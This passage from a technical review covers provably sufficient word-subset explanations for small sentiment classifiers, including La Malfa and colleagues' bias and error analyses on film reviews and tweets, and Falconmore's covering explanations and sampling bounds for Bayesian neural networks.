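If each word counts as one feature, a text has far fewer features than an image, so the deletion method should suit text well. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, explaining the classification of a 100-word review would take at most 100 minutes. For De Palma and colleagues' seven-layer network, explaining the classification of a 784-pixel digit took about 74 minutes. Explaining a convolutional text classifier of similar size looks feasible, although one without the same robustness training might be much harder to verify. De Palma and colleagues warn that text may require substantial changes to their method because words are discrete.

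Few of the newer results concern text. Bassan and colleagues ran their merging method on one of the small sentence classifiers from the annual verification competition. The explanations contained 6.67 features on average and took 0.66 seconds to compute, compared with 0.71 seconds without merging. These explanations are proved, but the classifier's input is a vector that represents the whole sentence, so the features appear to be coordinates of that vector, which don't show which words mattered. Most proved explanations made of words still come from La Malfa and colleagues, for networks with at most about 20,000 parameters.

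Most current text classifiers and language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to compute than for ReLU networks. Word-level explanations with proven guarantees still seem to be missing, or at least very rare, for transformer text classifiers.

Existing proofs for language models tend to concern their internal parts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a proof about a circuit of three connections that helps a model the size of GPT-2 close quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and required changes to the model, including removing its normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. It establishes something about the role of these connections on those prompts but does not identify which words guarantee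 an output.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient subset of its input along with each prediction. In tests on several kinds of network for classifying images and text, the subsets were short, and the method was faster than explaining an ordinary network afterwards and about as accurate in its predictions. However, the training doesn't guarantee that the subset chosen for a new input will be sufficient.

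How hard it is to check such a subset depends on what "sufficient" means. One version replaces every free word with the special mask token that many transformers see during training. Checking this takes one run of the network on the masked text, but the result covers only that one replacement. Another version requires the label to hold for every value in a perturbation set, as a robust explanation guarantees. A verifier could check the network's suggested subset with a single call, if it could handle the network. The deletion method could then remove any unnecessary words, using one more call per word in the subset.

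## What the explanations showed about sentiment classifiers

In experiments presented at an artificial intelligence conference in August 2021, La Malfa and colleagues explained sentiment classifiers' predictions for 40 texts from each of three collections that researchers often use to test such classifiers. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains longer film reviews, and the Twitter collection contains tweets.

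| Collection | Training texts | Words in explained texts | Parameters per network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 117,220 | 10–50 | 1,300–10,000 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Twitter | 1.55 million | 10–50 | 3,000–18,000 | 0.77–0.81 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25–100 | 5,000–17,000 | 0.69–0.81 |

The networks were either fully connected or convolutional and had between three and six layers. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so some of these were poor classifiers. The worst IMDB network got almost a third of its test reviews wrong. (A few published examples come from networks outside these ranges, such as one for Twitter with an accuracy of 0.74.)

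La Malfa and colleagues chose the 120 texts themselves, half positive and half negative. They deliberately included strongly worded texts and texts that classifiers often get wrong, such as double negations and reviews with mixed feelings. This is a sensible way to find interesting cases, but we can't infer from such a sample how often an ordinary prediction is biased or depends on an irrelevant word.

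### Sensible and strange explanations

One worked example in the team's code uses the review "This is a very bad movie". For a fully connected network with 25 input positions and boxes around 10 neighbours, "is" and "bad" guarantee the label, even if the other four words and all 19 padding tokens vary within their boxes at the same time. A person would expect "bad", but "is" looks odd. "Bad" alone can't be enough, or the algorithm would have returned it by itself. Another word might work in place of "is", since a text often has several optimal explanations.

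Another example is "Spencer is not a good guy", classified by a convolutional network for tweets, using boxes around 8 neighbours. The explanation contains "Spencer", "not" and a padding token. A person would probably have picked "not" and "good".

La Malfa and colleagues found that their explanations were generally short and consistent with the predicted sentiment. They report that explanations tended to make more sense for networks with higher accuracy or longer inputs, while those for weaker networks sometimes included words such as "film" and "and".

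The evidence for this trend is thin. The comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks used three texts, and the two designs had almost the same accuracy (0.88 and 0.89 on SST, and 0.77 for both on Twitter). The comparison of input lengths used another three texts. For IMDB, accuracy rose from 0.70 with 25 input words to 0.77 with 50 and 0.81 with 100, so the effect of accuracy can't be separated from that of length. Length also limits which words an explanation can include. One of the IMDB reviews has 31 words, and a network with 25 input positions can't read them all.

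La Malfa and colleagues judged the quality of the explanations by eye, but a strange word in an explanation doesn't always mean the network is worse. For the "satisfying summer blockbuster" review, for example, the algorithm may return either "it" or "satisfying". If it returned "it" for one network and "satisfying" for another, the second would look more sensible even if both networks had the same set of explanations. A fair comparison would use all of each network's OREs.

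### How explanations grow

La Malfa and colleagues also tracked how the explanations for two SST reviews changed as they increased epsilon or k. The network, which had 50 input positions and an accuracy of 0.89, labelled both reviews negative, although one was positive. The explanations grew as the perturbation sets became larger.

The shortest explanation can never get shorter as the perturbation set grows, so only how fast it lengthens is informative. This seems to vary a lot between texts. At an epsilon of 0.05, the "satisfying" review needed one fixed position, the "spellbinding" review two, and the "macabre" review six.

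A growing explanation can also lose words. Suppose the linear classifier for "a charming funny film" still has a margin of 2.9, but the boxes for some words grow faster than others as k increases:

| Word | Largest drop, smaller k | Largest drop, larger k |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| funny | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| film | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With the smaller k, fixing "charming" is enough, because the other words can lower the margin by only 1.3. With the larger k, "funny" and "film" can each flip the label alone, so the explanation must include both. It can leave out "charming", since "charming" and "a" together can lower the margin by only 2.8. The larger k therefore gives a longer explanation that shares no words with the first. Treating the words in an explanation as the most important ones is risky without checking other values of k. The published examples use values of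 k from 8 to 375, so the lengths of their explanations are not directly comparable.

### A test for bias

Some words should not affect a decision, such as the name of a film's director in a review. La Malfa and colleagues call these protected words, and they call a decision biased if changing only the protected words, within their perturbation sets, can change the label. If F is the set of all words in the text and P the set of protected ones, the decision is biased when

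M(x′) ≠ M(x) for some x′ in B_{F∖P}(t).

The idea comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), which proved that, for classifiers with yes-or-no features, a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient explanation contains a protected feature. La Malfa and colleagues proved the equivalent for bounded changes, where a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains a protected word.

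If the decision is biased, fixing all the unprotected words does not guarantee the label. By monotonicity, no smaller set of unprotected words guarantees it either, so every robust explanation contains a protected word. Conversely, if every robust explanation contains a protected word, the set of all unprotected words can't be robust, so some allowed change to the protected words alone must change the label, which means the decision is biased.

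One call to the verifier is therefore enough to check whether a decision is biased. The call fixes every unprotected word and lets the protected ones vary within the chosen perturbation sets. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the decision is biased. If it proves that none exists, the decision is unbiased within those sets. This should usually be one of the easier calls, because only a few words vary.

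La Malfa and colleagues instead gave protected words a prohibitive cost, like the one for padding, and ran a full search. If the optimal explanation still contains a protected word, every robust explanation contains at least one. This method takes many more calls to reach the same conclusion, but when the decision is unbiased, it also produces the shortest explanation without protected words.

With the original numbers for "a charming funny film", if "funny" is the only protected word, the decision is unbiased, because changing that word can lower the margin by at most 2.0, less than the 2.9 needed to change the prediction. Yet "funny" appears in one of the two shortest explanations, {"charming", "funny"}, though not in the other, {"charming", "film"}. If "charming" and "funny" are both protected, the decision is biased, because changing both can lower the margin by 4.5. Every robust explanation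 then contains at least one of the two words, although neither word is in all of them.

A protected word in one explanation is therefore not enough to show that the decision is biased. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes an applicant, Robin, whose admission has five sufficient explanations, three of which contain a protected feature. The decision is unbiased, but someone shown one of the five at random would have a 60% chance of seeing a protected feature.

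Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a protected feature appears in a sufficient explanation of any decision, the classifier makes a biased decision in at least one case, though not necessarily that one. In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. The decision to admit her is unbiased, because her grades and exam result are enough. But her grades and home town are also enough, so the town is part of a sufficient explanation and must make a difference in some other case. Nancy and Heather are women with good grades who failed the exam. The classifier admits Heather, who comes from a rich town, and rejects Nancy, who doesn't.

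A similar argument works for text. If a subset-minimal explanation contains a name, freeing that name as well must allow a counterexample. Putting the original name back into the counterexample restores the original label, because all the words in the explanation are then fixed again. The two inputs therefore differ only in the name but get different labels, as with "Spencer" in the tweet above. But the other words in those inputs may be vectors that don't correspond to any real text, so this is weaker evidence of bias than Lisa's case.

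### Names in film reviews

La Malfa and colleagues give three examples of biased decisions, all from fully connected networks that read only the first ten words of an SST review:

| Input | Perturbation set |
|---|---|
| "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida" | epsilon-ball, 0.05 |
| "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly" | box, k = 27 |
| "Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida" | box, k = 375 |

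In the first case, the search tried to exclude "Derrida", a philosopher's name, but still returned an explanation that contained it, along with "whether", "or", "are", "enlightened", "by" and "any". Changing "Derrida" can therefore flip the label even if the other nine words stay the same.

The label does depend on a name, but this is less surprising given the input, which ends before the reviewer gives an opinion. The network therefore has to classify the review from words that carry very little sentiment. In the *Frida* review, about half of the ten words are names. The *Austin Powers* case is more worrying, because the input includes "the right stuff" and changing only the names can still flip the label.

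An epsilon of 0.05 is also a small change, not enough to turn "good" into "excellent" or "car" with the vectors given earlier. If so small a change to one word flips the label, the prediction may have been close to flipping anyway. Running the same one-call test on each of the other nine words would be a useful control. If most of them can also flip the label, the prediction is fragile in general, rather than unusually sensitive to the name.

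Whether a decision counts as biased also depends on k. A decision that is biased for one value of k is biased for every larger value, because the boxes only grow, but it may be unbiased for smaller ones. So the result for *Frida* at k = 375 doesn't show that the decision would be biased at k = 27. Reporting the smallest k at which the names can flip the label would be more informative. A binary search between 1 and 375 can find this value with at most nine calls to the verifier. Finding the smallest k for ordinary words as well would show whether the network is unusually sensitive to names.

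A box around a name's nearest neighbours is arguably the wrong perturbation set for testing bias. The embeddings reflect sentiment, so the neighbours of "Derrida" need not be names, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any word. A more natural test is to replace the name with other philosophers' names and check whether the label changes. For one protected word and 100 alternative names, this takes 100 runs of the network and no verifier, so it would work for a model of any size. It becomes impractical only when several words vary over large sets.

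*NLPGuard* (2024), a framework for reducing classifiers' use of protected attributes, looks for these attributes across a whole classifier instead of in one decision. It was tested on classifiers including a version of BERT trained on tweets and Reddit comments about India's 2019 election. BERT is a transformer much larger than the 2021 networks. Of the 200 words listed for negative predictions, 16 were protected attributes, as were 11 of the 200 for positive predictions. This is a useful warning about the classifier, but it does not show that changing those words would change any particular decision.

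### Diagnosing a mistake

La Malfa and colleagues also used explanations to investigate errors. Their main example is the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", which a fully connected network mislabelled. They computed the explanation with boxes around 8 neighbours and highlighted "not" as a word the network is too sensitive to. They attribute the error to the network treating "not" as a sign of a negative review, rather than as part of a double negation with "dreadful".

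The proof establishes that the words in the explanation guarantee the negative label as long as the other words stay within their boxes. Because the explanation is optimal, it also needs each of its words. If "not" could vary as well, some allowed change would make the label positive. But the proof doesn't show whether "not" raises or lowers the score in the original sentence, or how the network treats other negated sentences.

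The diagnosis is still plausible. In the later tests by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, small networks did no better than guessing on simple negation. One could check it for this network by replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful" and running both sentences with and without "not". If m is the positive score minus the negative score, the quantity to calculate is

D = [m(not, dreadful) − m(dreadful)] − [m(not, wonderful) − m(wonderful)].

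A network that treats "not" as just another negative word lowers the score by about the same amount in both sentences, so D is close to zero. A network that handles the negation correctly raises the score for "not dreadful" and lowers it for "not wonderful", so D is clearly positive. D could also be positive when the label is wrong, which would mean the network accounts for the negation only partly.

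Four sentences are too few to support a general claim about negation. To test such a claim, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose generating many texts according to a linguistic rule, such as "negate the sentiment". A classifier is robust to the rule if its expected performance on these texts is at least p − τ, where p is its normal performance and τ is a small tolerance. If performance means accuracy and τ is 0.05, a network with a normal accuracy of 0.82 would need at least 0.77 on the negated texts to count as robust.

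Even a network that consistently fails on negation may have a way of processing it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components that process negation correctly inside language models that often answer questions involving negation wrongly. Attention in the later layers favours simple shortcuts, and switching off that attention greatly improves accuracy. A similar intervention on the sentiment network would be much better evidence for La Malfa and colleagues' diagnosis than the explanation is.

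Negation also remains difficult for much larger models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models give the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model may answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

La Malfa and colleagues' other example of an error is the tweet "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?", which a network with an accuracy of 0.74 labelled negative. They again attribute the error to excessive sensitivity to words with a strong positive or negative association. "Isn't" is an obvious candidate, although here it is only part of a request for agreement and doesn't negate "beautiful". Running the network on the tweet without "isn't it" would be a quick check.

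## Covering explanations for Bayesian neural networks

Every explanation so far describes one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, ends up with different weights and often with almost the same accuracy. The two networks may need different parts of the input to reach the same label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and kept only the 5% of each photograph's pixels that mattered most to it. The network still classified 94.8% of the photographs correctly. A second network, which differed only in its random start, got 25.8% right from the same pixels. (Carter and colleagues blanked out the other pixels instead of letting them vary, so these subsets do not come with a proof.)

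Falconmore therefore looked for explanations that many networks share. The networks came from a Bayesian neural network, which in effect supplies slightly different networks for the same task.

### A distribution over networks

Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before training, and the training data turn this into a posterior:

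p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

Here w is the full list of weights, D is the training data, and p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct labels. Weight settings that fit the data well become more probable, but usually no single setting has all the probability.

Each set of weights drawn from the posterior defines an ordinary network, which a verifier can check. To classify a text, the Bayesian network averages the softmax outputs of networks across the posterior, in practice using a sample of them, and picks the label with the highest average. If the sampled networks disagree about a text, the prediction is uncertain.

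Computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible for neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) describes two common approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights, and the samples approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, and scales better. Falconmore thought Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the best information about uncertainty but found it very hard to tune, and used a variational method for the sentiment classifiers. Weights drawn from a Gaussian cluster around their mean, so the networks sampled this way probably resemble each other more than the ones Carter and colleagues trained separately.

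A Bayesian neural network's weights are random, so its explanations are random too. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about saliency scores, and *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) defines the resulting "explanation distribution". Sampling weights and explaining each sampled network gives an estimate of this distribution. Explaining with subsets of words is more complicated, because a single network can have several equally good explanations.

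### The most widely shared explanation

Falconmore deals with ties by keeping every tied explanation. Each sampled network contributes all its OREs for the text (its ORE collection), so the result doesn't depend on which tied explanation the algorithm finds first.

The sampled networks may not all predict the same label, so Falconmore groups them by label and explains each group separately. For N networks that predict label s, the collections E*₁, …, E*_N form a multiset, which is a set that can contain the same item more than once, so a collection shared by 60 networks counts 60 times. Falconmore calls this multiset a Bayes-optimal robust explanation, although it is a long list of explanations that few people would want to read.

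The covering explanation condenses the list to one subset of words, the one that appears in the most collections:

E_cov ∈ arg max over E of Σᵢ 1[E ∈ E*ᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When the collections contain OREs, the full name is a Bayes-optimal robust covering explanation. The covering probability is the chance that a newly sampled network's collection contains this subset, and the estimate is its share of the sample:

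p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[E_cov ∈ E*ᵢ].

Falconmore gives an example with three networks and five features:

| Network | Explanation collection |
|---|---|
| first | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |
| second | {x₂, x₃}, {x₃, x₄}, {x₃, x₄, x₅} |
| third | {x₅}, {x₂, x₃} |

The subset {x₂, x₃} is in all three collections, so it is the covering explanation, with an estimated probability of 1. The example shows how the counting works, but these could not be ORE collections if costs are positive. The subset {x₃, x₄, x₅} would always have a higher cost than {x₃, x₄}, so they could not both be optimal for the second network.

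The name comes from code coverage in software testing, which measures how much of a program a set of tests runs. (For an anchor, coverage instead refers to how many inputs the rule applies to.) The name suggests an explanation assembled from parts of all the others. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for saliency scores by taking a percentile of each feature's score across the sampled networks. A high percentile gives roughly the union of the features that matter to different networks, and a low one gives roughly the intersection.

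Falconmore objects that this treats each feature separately and loses the connections between them. If half the networks need "not" and "dreadful" while the other half need "nearly" and "expected", all four words have the same frequency, so the frequencies don't show which words belong together. Falconmore also wants the final explanation to keep the robustness and optimality of an ORE, and so chooses the dominant subset over a union.

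The argument works for optimality but not for robustness. Combining the words of one ORE from each sampled network gives a set that contains a robust explanation for every network in the sample, so by monotonicity it guarantees the label in all of them. The dominant subset is only certain to guarantee the label in the networks whose collections contain it. The drawback of a union is its length, since with 100 networks it could easily include the whole text. An intersection can be too small. The only word common to {"charming", "funny"} and {"charming", "film"} is "charming", which is not enough to guarantee the label in a network with those two OREs.

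### Covering probability and sufficiency

The covering probability counts only the networks in which a subset is robust and has the lowest possible cost. The abstract of Falconmore's thesis overstates what this measures when it says the covering probability gives "how likely the explanation is to imply the prediction", because a subset only has to be robust to imply a network's prediction.

Suppose three sampled networks are linear classifiers that all give "a charming funny film" a margin of 2.9 but differ in how far each word can lower it:

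| Network | charming | funny | film | a | OREs | Largest drop with "charming" and "funny" fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | {charming, funny}, {charming, film} | 1.5 |
| second | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | {charming} | 1.3 |
| third | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | {charming, funny} | 1.5 |

The covering explanation is {"charming", "funny"}, which appears in two of the three collections and scores 2/3. But every value in the last column is below 2.9, so these two words guarantee the label in all three networks. The pair is missing from the second network's collection only because "charming" alone guarantees the label there.

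Let c(E) be the probability that E is an ORE of a sampled network, and r(E) the probability that E is robust for it. Every ORE is robust, so

c(E) ≤ r(E),

and the covering probability is only a lower bound on how likely the subset is to guarantee the label. The gap can be as large as possible. In the first network, {"a", "funny", "film"} is robust but never optimal, so if every sampled network were like that one, this set would have c = 0 and r = 1.

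The subset with the highest c need not have the highest r either. Suppose that, out of ten networks, four have {"charming"} as their only ORE, three have only {"charming", "funny"}, and three have only {"charming", "film"}:

| Subset | Share in which it is an ORE | Share in which it is robust |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| charming, funny | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| charming, film | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| charming, funny, film | 0 | 1.0 |

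The covering explanation is "charming", which fails to guarantee the label in six of the ten networks. Adding one word would reduce the failures to three, and adding two would eliminate them. Someone who wants a subset that is sufficient in most plausible networks should measure robustness directly, by counting the networks in which the subset guarantees the label.

This is also easier to compute. By monotonicity, the share of networks in which a set is robust never falls as the set grows. The deletion method therefore still works, whereas it fails when the probability concerns the values of the free features. A program could start with the whole text and free a word whenever at least 90% of the sampled networks still guarantee the label. For a ten-word review and 100 networks, this would take at most 1,000 calls to the verifier and wouldn't require finding every ORE of every network.

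Similar explanations exist for random forests, which classify by a majority vote of many decision trees. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) defines a majoritary reason as a set of features that guarantees the label in more than half of the trees and stops doing so if any feature is removed. An algorithm can find one by deleting each feature that the guarantee doesn't need, in time proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) computes the same kind of explanation by searching for the features that can vary and fixing the rest.

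If a set guarantees the label in more than half of the trees, it also guarantees the forest's vote, but the reverse isn't true. In one of Audemard and colleagues' examples, a forest of three trees recognises *Cattleya* orchids from four yes-or-no features. For a plant with all four, fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are enough to guarantee the forest's answer, but every majoritary reason has three features. When only fragrance and sympodial growth are fixed, at least two trees always vote yes, but which two depends on the other features.

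A Bayesian neural network averages probabilities instead of counting votes, so a subset that is robust in a majority of the networks may not guarantee its label. Suppose three equally weighted networks give the positive label probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 after some allowed change to the free words. Two of the three classify the text as positive, but the average is about 0.43, so the Bayesian label is negative. With two possible labels, a subset that is robust in every network does guarantee the Bayesian label, because the average of probabilities above 0.5 is also above 0.5.

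Wicker and colleagues separate these two questions for a region of inputs T and a set of acceptable outputs S. Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction stays in S throughout T. Probabilistic robustness is

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w of (f_w(x) is in S for every x in T),

where f_w is the network with weights w. If T contains every input that an explanation allows and S contains the outputs for the current label, this is the probability that a random network treats the explanation as sufficient. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) takes the other approach and defines a sufficient reason for an ensemble as a whole, which is closer to decision robustness.

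Wicker and colleagues also compute bounds on P_safe without sampling error. They draw small boxes around sampled weights and use range arithmetic to prove that every network in a box is safe. The total posterior probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound, and one minus the total for provably unsafe boxes is an upper bound. But a box contains very little probability when there are many weights. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends three standard deviations either way for each weight contains only about 7% of the probability, and wider boxes make the ranges looser. Still, helped by training against adversarial examples, Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a network with 471,000 parameters.

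P_safe is taken over all networks in the posterior, while Falconmore's covering probability is taken only over those that predict the label in question. If 60% of the networks label a text negative and a subset is an ORE in half of those, its covering probability is 0.5, but it is an ORE for that label in only 30% of all networks. The covering probability should therefore be reported with the share of networks that predict the label.

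### How accurate 100 samples are

Falconmore estimated each covering probability from a sample of 100 networks. The guarantee for such estimates goes back to Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, who estimated how likely a Bayesian network is to have an adversarial example near a given input. Each sampled network either has the property or doesn't, so sampling networks is like tossing a biased coin. Falconmore gives the number of samples needed as

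n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²),

where θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger one. This is Hoeffding's bound, which the thesis calls a Chernoff bound.

With 100 sampled networks and γ = 0.05, θ is about 0.136. If a subset fixed in advance has an estimated probability of 0.63, its true probability is between about 0.49 and 0.77 with 95% confidence. Reducing θ to 0.05 would take 738 sampled networks.

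The formula is right, but Falconmore's worked figure is wrong. The thesis states that an error of 0.01 with a confidence of 0.99 requires 3,516 samples, while the formula gives 26,492. The lower figure comes from setting γ to the confidence, 0.99, instead of the chance of failure, 0.01. With 3,516 samples, the error at 99% confidence is about 0.027. The same mistake with 100 samples and 95% confidence would give an error of 0.06, less than half the correct value.

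The bound also assumes that the subset was chosen before anyone looked at the sample. A covering explanation is the subset that scored highest in the sample, so its score is biased upwards. If ten subsets each have a true probability of 0.5, independently of one another, the highest of their scores in a sample of 100 networks is about 0.58 on average. For a ten-word text, an error margin of 0.23 holds for all 1,024 subsets at once, and therefore for the one chosen.

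It is better to choose the subset with one sample and score it with another, which brings the margin back to 0.136. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tests a method with an independent check of this kind for counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs that would receive a different outcome. For a covering explanation, the second sample could also be used to measure sufficiency directly, with one call to the verifier per network. If the subset were robust in all 100 new networks, its true probability of being robust would be at least 0.97, with 95% confidence.

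### Results on film reviews

Falconmore tested covering explanations on 50 reviews from SST, balanced between positive and negative. The Bayesian network read at most ten words, had fully connected layers of 16, 8 and 2 units, and reached an accuracy of 81.5%. Larger and convolutional networks were at most one percentage point more accurate but took much longer to explain, which mattered because the experiment required up to 100 ORE collections per review. The perturbation sets were k-nearest-neighbour boxes, and padding and stand-alone punctuation had a prohibitive cost.

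The average covering probability was 0.63. Falconmore lists six examples, all of which the network classified correctly:

| Review | Covering explanation | Covering probability | Prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a fluid and mesmerizing sequence of images" | fluid, mesmerizing | 1.0 | 0 |
| "gives ample opportunity for largescale action and suspense" | largescale | 0.74 | 0 |
| "prosaic and dull" | dull | 0.66 | 0 |
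| "you're likely to have one helluva time at the movies" | helluva, movies | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| "there's a lot of good material here" | a, lot, good | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| "impress even those viewers ... eurofilm pretension" | impress, those, viewers, eurofilm | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The prediction variance measures how much the sampled networks disagree about the label. With each prediction counted as 0 or 1, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that predict positive. A variance of 0.03 means that about 97 of the 100 networks agreed. (The 0.002 is puzzling, because a single dissenting network out of 100 already gives 0.0099.)

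Falconmore observes that explanations with higher probabilities tended to contain more words that express an opinion. "Fluid" and "mesmerizing" fit this pattern, but "largescale" at 0.74 doesn't fit well, and six chosen examples can't establish a trend.

A low score can also be misleading for a long explanation. A ten-word review has ten subsets of one word but 210 subsets of four. If each network had a single four-word ORE chosen at random, any particular one would score about 0.005, so 0.28 represents a lot of agreement. A high score can mislead when explanations tie. If any one word of a review guaranteed the label in every network, each word would have a covering probability of 1, and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

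This affects the most worrying result, a review whose covering explanation was the single word "Eyres", with a probability of 1. Falconmore takes the word to refer to a filmmaker and treats the result as unwanted behaviour that more varied training data might correct. In every sampled network, fixing that word guaranteed the label however the other words varied within their boxes. That is a good reason to investigate, but other words in the review might also have been enough on their own, so one would still have to run the earlier bias test, with one call per sampled network.

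Falconmore also compared three quantities across the 50 reviews. Pearson's coefficient measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares the rank orders:

| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| prediction variance and covering probability | −0.35 | −0.60 |
| prediction variance and explanation length | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| covering probability and explanation length | −0.55 | −0.57 |

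The first row covers only the few reviews with a variance above zero, so it is limited evidence that networks that disagree about the label also disagree more about the explanation. Still, that relationship is plausible. The link between probability and length may exist partly because there are more long subsets.

The reviews with zero variance are more informative. Their covering probabilities varied across the whole range, so the sampled networks can all predict the same label even when the optimal set of words that guarantees it differs between them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar phenomenon, decision-basis multiplicity, in which models of comparable accuracy make the same decision using different features. It measures this with saliency scores and warns that disagreement between explanations does not prove that the models'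 mechanisms differ. The same caution applies to OREs. In the earlier example, the second and third networks have no ORE in common, yet they differ mainly in how much weight they give to "funny".

### Uncertainty about single words

The list of collections also contains information about individual words. For each word, Falconmore calculates q, the share of sampled networks in which the word appears in at least one ORE. The word's feature uncertainty is the binary entropy of q:

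H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is highest, at 1, when q is 0.5, and it falls to 0 when the word is in every collection or in none.

Falconmore ranks the words within a covering explanation by feature uncertainty, lowest first. For "entertaining enough and worth a look", the order is "entertaining", "enough", "a". For "represents an auspicious feature debut for Chaiken", it is "Chaiken", "auspicious", "represents", "an". Falconmore describes the name ranking first as a weakness of the network, since "auspicious" is the word that expresses an opinion.

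Low entropy doesn't always mean that a word matters, however, because it is also low for words that almost never appear. One of the reviews in the thesis begins "Todd Solondz takes aim on political correctness". Among the networks that labelled it positive, some of the figures were:

| Word | q | Feature uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Solondz | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| political | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| suburban | 0.50 | 1.00 |
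| and | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| on | 0.07 | 0.37 |

If entropy ranked the whole review, "on" would come first, and "and" would tie with "Solondz".

Ranking only the words in the covering explanation avoids most of this problem. Any collection that contains the covering explanation contains all of its words, so each word's q is at least as high as the covering probability. If the covering probability is 0.5 or more, the word with the lowest entropy also has the highest q. Below 0.5, the ranking can be wrong. For example, with a covering probability of 0.28, a word with q = 0.3 (entropy 0.88) would rank above a word with q = 0.6 (entropy 0.97).

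Using q itself would be simpler and would work for any word. *Bayes-PD* (2026), which applies a Bayesian network to protein binding data, reports a similar measure, the percentage of 100 sampled networks in which a feature's saliency score exceeds a threshold.

Even a high q can be hard to interpret when a network has many OREs. For one of Falconmore's ordinary networks, any one of nine positions in the "satisfying summer blockbuster" review was enough to guarantee the prediction. If this were true of every sampled network, "it" and "satisfying" would both have q = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.

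Falconmore also averaged feature uncertainty over the reviews to describe the whole classifier. Adjectives had the lowest average uncertainty, as expected in a sentiment task, and many of the words with the lowest uncertainty clearly expressed an opinion. Rare words such as "chaiken" and "chafing" also had low uncertainty. Falconmore concludes that these rare words are building blocks of OREs and that the network relies too much on words it probably never saw in training. This is plausible for "chaiken", which appears in a covering explanation. For "chafing", low uncertainty alone could equally mean that the word is hardly ever in an ORE.

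For reviews on which the sampled networks disagreed, Falconmore compared q between the two labels. In "feminist action fantasy", all three words had a q between 0.84 and 0.96 for both labels, which suggests that the networks needed nearly the whole text to guarantee either label. Such comparisons can depend on very few networks. For another review, the prediction variance of 0.14 implies that only about 17 in 100 networks predicted the less common label. With 17 networks, the error margin at 95% confidence is 0.33.

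Falconmore found no significant correlation between a review's prediction variance and either the average or the maximum uncertainty of its features. Falconmore had expected both to be high when the prediction was uncertain, which would have made it possible to trace that uncertainty to particular words.

This may be partly because of how the measures work. The prediction variance was zero for most reviews, which leaves little to correlate with. The maximum is also close to 1 whenever a single word has a q between about 0.35 and 0.65, which is likely in a review of several words. Even without these limitations, there is no strong reason to expect a correlation. Every network can be confident about the label while a word is in only half of the ORE collections, because another word would do equally well in the other half.

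### Explanations that hold across models

No one seems to have developed covering explanations for text much further since 2022, but several methods address the same problem for other kinds of explanation. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep only the statements about feature importance that all well-performing models agree on. If some models rank "charming" above "funny" and others do the reverse, the two words are left unranked. This is stricter than a covering explanation, which can be chosen even if only a minority of models support it, and it shows where models disagree instead of picking one view.

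*But are you sure* (Marx, Park and colleagues) constructs a set of explanations that contains, with high probability, the explanation of the best possible model, which is unknown because training data are limited. A rough equivalent for OREs would be to report several of the most common subsets, enough that at least 95% of the sampled collections contain one of them. This would be more informative than reporting only the most common subset, with a probability of 0.28.

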